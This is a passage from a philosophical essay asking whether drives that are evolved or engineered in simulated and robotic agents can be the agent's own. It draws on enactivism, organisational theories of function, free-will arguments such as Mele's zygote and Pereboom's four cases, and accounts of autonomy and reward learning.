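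The genotype in Kanagawa and Doya's predator world is almost literally a genetic table of needs, consisting of four numbers that stay fixed for the agent's life. Dreyfus's objection applies even though mutation and selection set these numbers, because a weight for food does not become more definite when the agent eats, whether it evolved or was written by hand.

Some reward learning comes closer to what Dreyfus described. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an inborn liking for companionship and athletic displays that becomes attached to one football team, the Detroit Lions, through time spent with a father and friends. The underlying standard of satisfaction still doesn't change, whereas Dreyfus thought people can modify or override even their instinctual needs.

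John Haugeland made a related point in 1979, when he wrote that computers don't give a damn. According to the lecture notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he meant that a computer has no sense of self for events to enlarge or diminish. Guilt, shame and embarrassment depend on such a sense, and Haugeland thought that nobody could fully understand human language without it. Someone translating an embarrassing story into German, for example, has to see why it is embarrassing. A programmer could give an agent a large negative reward whenever people laughed at it, but this would change its behaviour without giving it a sense of self.

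Haugeland was writing about language, and his demand is too strong for drives in general. A mouse probably never feels embarrassed, but its hunger is surely its own. A weaker requirement is that the agent have something to lose.

### Having to keep going

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that living things have something to lose because of their metabolism, the constant chemical activity by which a body rebuilds itself from food. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote his comparison of an organism with a torpedo that steers towards its target by feedback. The torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an organism no longer exists once its activity stops for good. Jonas concluded that every organism has at least one concern, to carry on existing, and that a feedback device has none.

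Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) based a theory of function on a similar idea in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. Like the selected-effects theory, theirs explains why a trait exists by its effects, but the effects that count are those in the body as it works now. A heart continues to exist partly because the blood it pumps feeds the body's tissues, including the heart itself.

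On this organisational account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
2. That organisation, in turn, produces or maintains the trait.
3. The system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

The first two conditions form a loop, which Mossio and colleagues call closure. A candle flame has a simple loop, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it. But the flame has no distinct parts, so nothing in it has a function. The loop also explains malfunction. A heart is supposed to pump because the system that maintains the heart would otherwise collapse.

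These conditions do not depend on ancestry, so even Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as its beating helped keep him alive.

The conditions are harder for a simulated animal to meet. Suppose one of Kanagawa and Doya's prey has an evolved reward for eating. The reward leads it to eat, which keeps its energy above zero, so the weight for food helps the animal to persist. But the animal does not rebuild the weight, which is a number that stays in the computer's memory until the program deletes the animal. Eating does preserve the number by preventing the deletion, but only because a person wrote a rule linking low energy to deletion, whereas a starving mouse falls apart without any such rule. All of this would be equally true of a weight that an engineer had typed in.

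### Why evolving a robot is not enough

Froese and Ziemke work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which holds that minds develop out of the self-maintenance of living things. They argue that neither explicit design nor artificial evolution gives a robot goals of its own, and they set two requirements an agent must meet to have such goals.

The first is constitutive autonomy, which requires the agent to consist of processes that produce and sustain one another and together keep it from disintegrating. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart.

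The second requirement, adaptivity, comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. A self-producing cell without this ability either exists or does not, so nothing short of its destruction could be bad for it. A cell that detects water loss and responds to it can be better or worse off.

Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. They add an arbitrary rule that it must also stay on one half of the table. An observer can count it as failing whenever it crosses the middle, but crossing makes no difference to the robot. They make the same point about a robot by Domenico Parisi that has inputs for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer gives them that meaning.

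Replacing the designer's rule with selection does not remove this problem. Froese and Ziemke count a standard as external whether a designer states it or an evolutionary algorithm imposes it implicitly. They also point out that evolution needs individuals that can already reproduce, so it cannot explain how a self-maintaining individual comes to exist. In simulated evolution, a person supplies the first individuals. Kanagawa and Doya's, for example, had complete bodies and a store of energy before selection began.

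Di Paolo wrote in 2003 that a robot cares about what it is doing only in a figurative sense. He had earlier evolved simulated robots that approached lights and whose neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a preset range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first moved away from the light. Some later recovered, although their ancestors had never faced this problem. The instability that drove the recovery was inside the robot, so it is a better candidate than a hunger counter for something at stake for the robot. But the robot would have continued to exist even if it had not recovered and its neurons had stayed unstable.

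If Froese and Ziemke are right, evolution is neither sufficient nor necessary for a drive to be an agent's own. If a chemist made a self-maintaining, adaptive cell from simple ingredients, the cell would have a stake in its own survival despite having no ancestors. Froese and Ziemke doubt that anyone could assemble such an agent part by part, and think engineers would instead have to create conditions in which it could form itself.

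### Drives that shorten life

Many animal drives work against the animal's survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. If a drive belongs to an animal because it helps maintain that animal, the urge to spawn does not belong to the salmon.

The organisational account faces the same difficulty with reproductive traits. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to these traits by treating parent and offspring as stages of one organisation that maintains itself across generations. This gives spawning a function, but it explains ownership less well, because spawning maintains the lineage while the individual salmon dies.

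Human motives can be further removed from survival. A hunger striker's commitment to a cause may be more fully her own than her appetite is. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer an account that could fit such cases, because its standards come from how an individual's present goals and habits of action depend on one another. They use the example of a well-known error in infants, in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place reaches there again after watching someone hide it in another. They explain this as a lack of coordination among the baby's own goals and habits, so the baby fails by a standard that does not come from evolution. If this kind of coordination is enough to give an agent its own standards, a learning machine with many interdependent goals might have them without a metabolism.

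Other critics question the step from self-maintenance to purpose. *Living systems* accepts that organisms and their environments continually affect each other, but denies that this entitles enactivists to speak of purposes. A whirlpool also persists by drawing in water, and few people would say that persisting is good for it. Mossio and colleagues can exclude the whirlpool because it lacks distinct parts, but it is not obvious why distinct parts should make survival valuable. Froese and Ziemke concede that their conclusion does not follow by logical necessity, but defend it as the view that makes best sense of the difference between organisms and present machines.

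### Is simulated energy enough?

Froese and Ziemke doubt that a robot has more at stake if it must find its own power than if it is plugged into a wall, because a robot with an empty battery is still the same robot. One of Doya's Cyber Rodents, for example, would run again if someone recharged it.

But tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in damp moss, can also dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive when they get wet. Jonas therefore cannot distinguish machines from organisms simply by saying that machines survive being switched off. Repair is a better contrast, because a revived tardigrade mends its own damaged cells, while a robot needs an engineer to fix a worn motor.

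A simulated agent's battery is only a number, and enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-maintaining system can itself be self-maintaining. In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simulation of a cell in which a catalyst turns nearby particles into links. The links join to form a membrane around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. This simulated cell maintains itself if self-maintenance is a pattern of dependence among parts, but not if self-maintenance requires matter and energy to do physical work. The only physical work is done by the computer's chips, which run equally well whether the membrane holds or breaks. Froese and Ziemke use such models as aids to understanding and leave open whether natural agency has material requirements.

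Kanagawa and Doya's animals would probably fail under either answer, because they don't build or repair their bodies even within the simulation. Each remains an intact disc until the program removes it. A researcher could give them the kind of stake Jonas described only by changing how their bodies work, not by selecting on their reward weights for longer.

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, objects that AI researchers measure intelligence by tasks that have no relevance for the agent. As a first step towards a remedy, Sims suggests "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued existence. This condition seems easier to meet, and Yoshida's battery-charging agent appears to meet it even though its reward was engineered. If self-concern makes a drive an agent's own, then an engineered drive can be the agent's own.

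### Motives that somebody planted

Philosophers of free will have asked more directly whether a planner makes a difference. Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), takes place in a deterministic universe, in which the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg cell, inside a woman called Mary. She has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do something that she wants done. Ernie grows up normally, thinks carefully and acts on his own judgement. The argument then runs:

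1. Because of the way Diana produced him, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. In these respects, Ernie does not differ significantly from someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

Mele does not endorse the argument. Its second premise is the one that bears on evolved drives, because it implies that a planned motive and one that arose blindly are equivalent. Someone who accepts this premise can still reject the first and conclude that Ernie is as free as anyone else.

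Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum commits a selfish murder. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, ordinary deterministic causes did. Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in the first case and finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. Michael McKenna replies that the argument can start from the fourth case instead. If Plum may well be responsible there, and the cases do not differ in any relevant way, then the programmed Plum may be responsible too.

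Pereboom also considers replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible, which suggests that the neuroscientists' intentions were not what excused Plum.

Simulated evolution provides an even closer comparison, because a researcher can repeat a run exactly by reusing its random seed. Suppose the prey in her simulated world unexpectedly evolve a fear of predators on Monday, and she runs it again with the same seed on Tuesday because she wants fearful prey. On Tuesday she is in Diana's position, yet every birth, death and reward weight is the same in both runs. She may be answerable for Tuesday's fear in a way that she was not for Monday's, but it is hard to see how the prey could own their fear in one run and not in the other.

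### Two agents with the same reward weights

Suppose selection gives a simulated prey animal a weight of 4 for food and −1.5 for seeing predators. An engineer who has never seen this animal gives a second one the same values for these weights and the other two. Both animals start with the same random network, in identical worlds with the same chance events, so they will make the same moves and learn the same things until they die. According to the selected-effects theory, only the first animal's fear was selected for avoiding predators. The organisational account treats the two alike because their present organisation is the same.

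Philosophers who study autonomy disagree about whether a desire's history matters. In Harry Frankfurt's structural account, published in 1971, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how that person's desires relate to one another. Someone who wants a drug may also have a second-order desire, a desire about which of their desires should move them to act. An addict who wants to be moved by the craving makes it his own, while one who struggles against it is moved by a force that is, in a sense, not his. Frankfurt held that it does not matter how the desires or the person's endorsement of them came about.

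Neither prey animal has desires about its desires, so neither owns its fear in Frankfurt's sense. If both could reflect, they would reflect in the same way and reach the same attitude, so a structural account can never distinguish between them.

On historical accounts, whether a drive is the agent's own depends at least partly on how the agent acquired it. In Mele's best-known example, Ann has become devoted to her work over many years. Beth is more relaxed until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Mele argues that Beth's new values are not authentically her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to examine and revise what she cares about.

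This doesn't separate the two prey animals either. Both had their weights from birth, before they had any abilities that selection or an engineer could bypass. Mele's test would apply if someone changed an animal's weights mid-life. For example, a prey animal that had learned to flee might suddenly be rewarded for approaching predators. If the animal were capable of reflection, Mele could say that this new motive was not its own. He could say so whether the new weight came from another animal's evolved genome or from an engineer, because his test depends on when and how the motive arrived.

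John Christman's historical account could lead to a different result. On this account, whether a desire is a person's own depends, roughly, on whether they would have resisted the way it developed if they had paid attention to the process. A reflective prey animal might accept a fear that had kept its ancestors alive but reject the same fear on learning that an engineer had installed it to keep the animal docile. It might also resent an evolved drive that had spread at the expense of its own welfare, as people sometimes resent jealousy or a craving for sugar. Whether a drive was the animal's own would then depend on its attitude to the drive's history, and an evolved origin would not automatically be more acceptable than an engineered one.

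Whether someone still controls an agent is often confused with where its drives came from. In Pereboom's first case, the neuroscientists still control Plum, whereas in the second they have finished their work. An engineer who can still rewrite an agent's reward has power over it, which could be a good reason to say that the agent's motives are not fully its own. But a researcher who runs an evolved population usually has the same power over its agents.

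### Rewards that the agent cannot revise

Sripada argues that neither an evolved nor an engineered reward can make an agent morally responsible, because biology or a designer must specify the reward before learning begins. An agent that receives a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes will choose the cheese unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know the consequences of its actions. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward is the standard by which it learns. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good, so Sripada concludes that it is not responsible for the bad things it does.

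Sripada considers several solutions. Giving the agent a larger world would not change its reward, and making its choices random would only make it less predictable. The agent could learn its reward, as Zheng and colleagues' agents did in effect over many lifetimes, but it would then need a higher-order standard that it had not chosen. A programmer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, but could equally have rewarded it for serving its selfish interests, and it would then have no motive to act on a moral argument.

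Another reply draws on Bayesian learning, in which people who start with different beliefs usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to an agent's value estimates, which experience corrects. The reward corresponds to the standard of accuracy a Bayesian learner uses to judge beliefs, and evidence does not revise that standard.

The argument depends heavily on the word "cannot". The agent could take the grapes if it preferred them, and many philosophers think that only obstacles such as chains or ignorance excuse an action. They would say that people should blame an agent that does wrong because it wants to. Whether or not they are right, responsibility requires more than ownership. Nobody chooses to have a capacity for hunger, but a person's hunger is still their own. Sripada regards it as an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement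 learners. If they are, the argument applies to them too, even though their basic rewards evolved.

### Goals, needs and feelings

An artificial agent can have goals without having needs. The Q-learning forager has goals by Butlin's test, and an agent that also plans with a model of its world can reasonably be said to act for reasons. But the forager has no needs in Jonas's sense, because it doesn't starve no matter how long it goes without food.

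Feelings raise a separate issue, since an agent could have an interest in avoiding pain even if its survival were never in danger. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what an AI system would need, besides consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. The capacity for such experiences is arguably enough to make a being matter morally, and may be necessary. Butlin starts from the idea that these experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A negative reward lowers an estimate in a table, but that may not be enough for anything in the agent to represent a predator as bad.

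Origin could still matter here, depending on what makes one thing represent another. If Millikan is right that representation depends on a history of selection, a state in the evolved prey animal might represent predators as things to avoid, while the same state in its hand-coded twin could do so only through the engineer's intentions or the twin's own learning. Barandiaran and Rama look for an account of representation that does not rely on evolutionary selection. If representation depends only on present organisation, either both animals represent the predator as bad or neither does.
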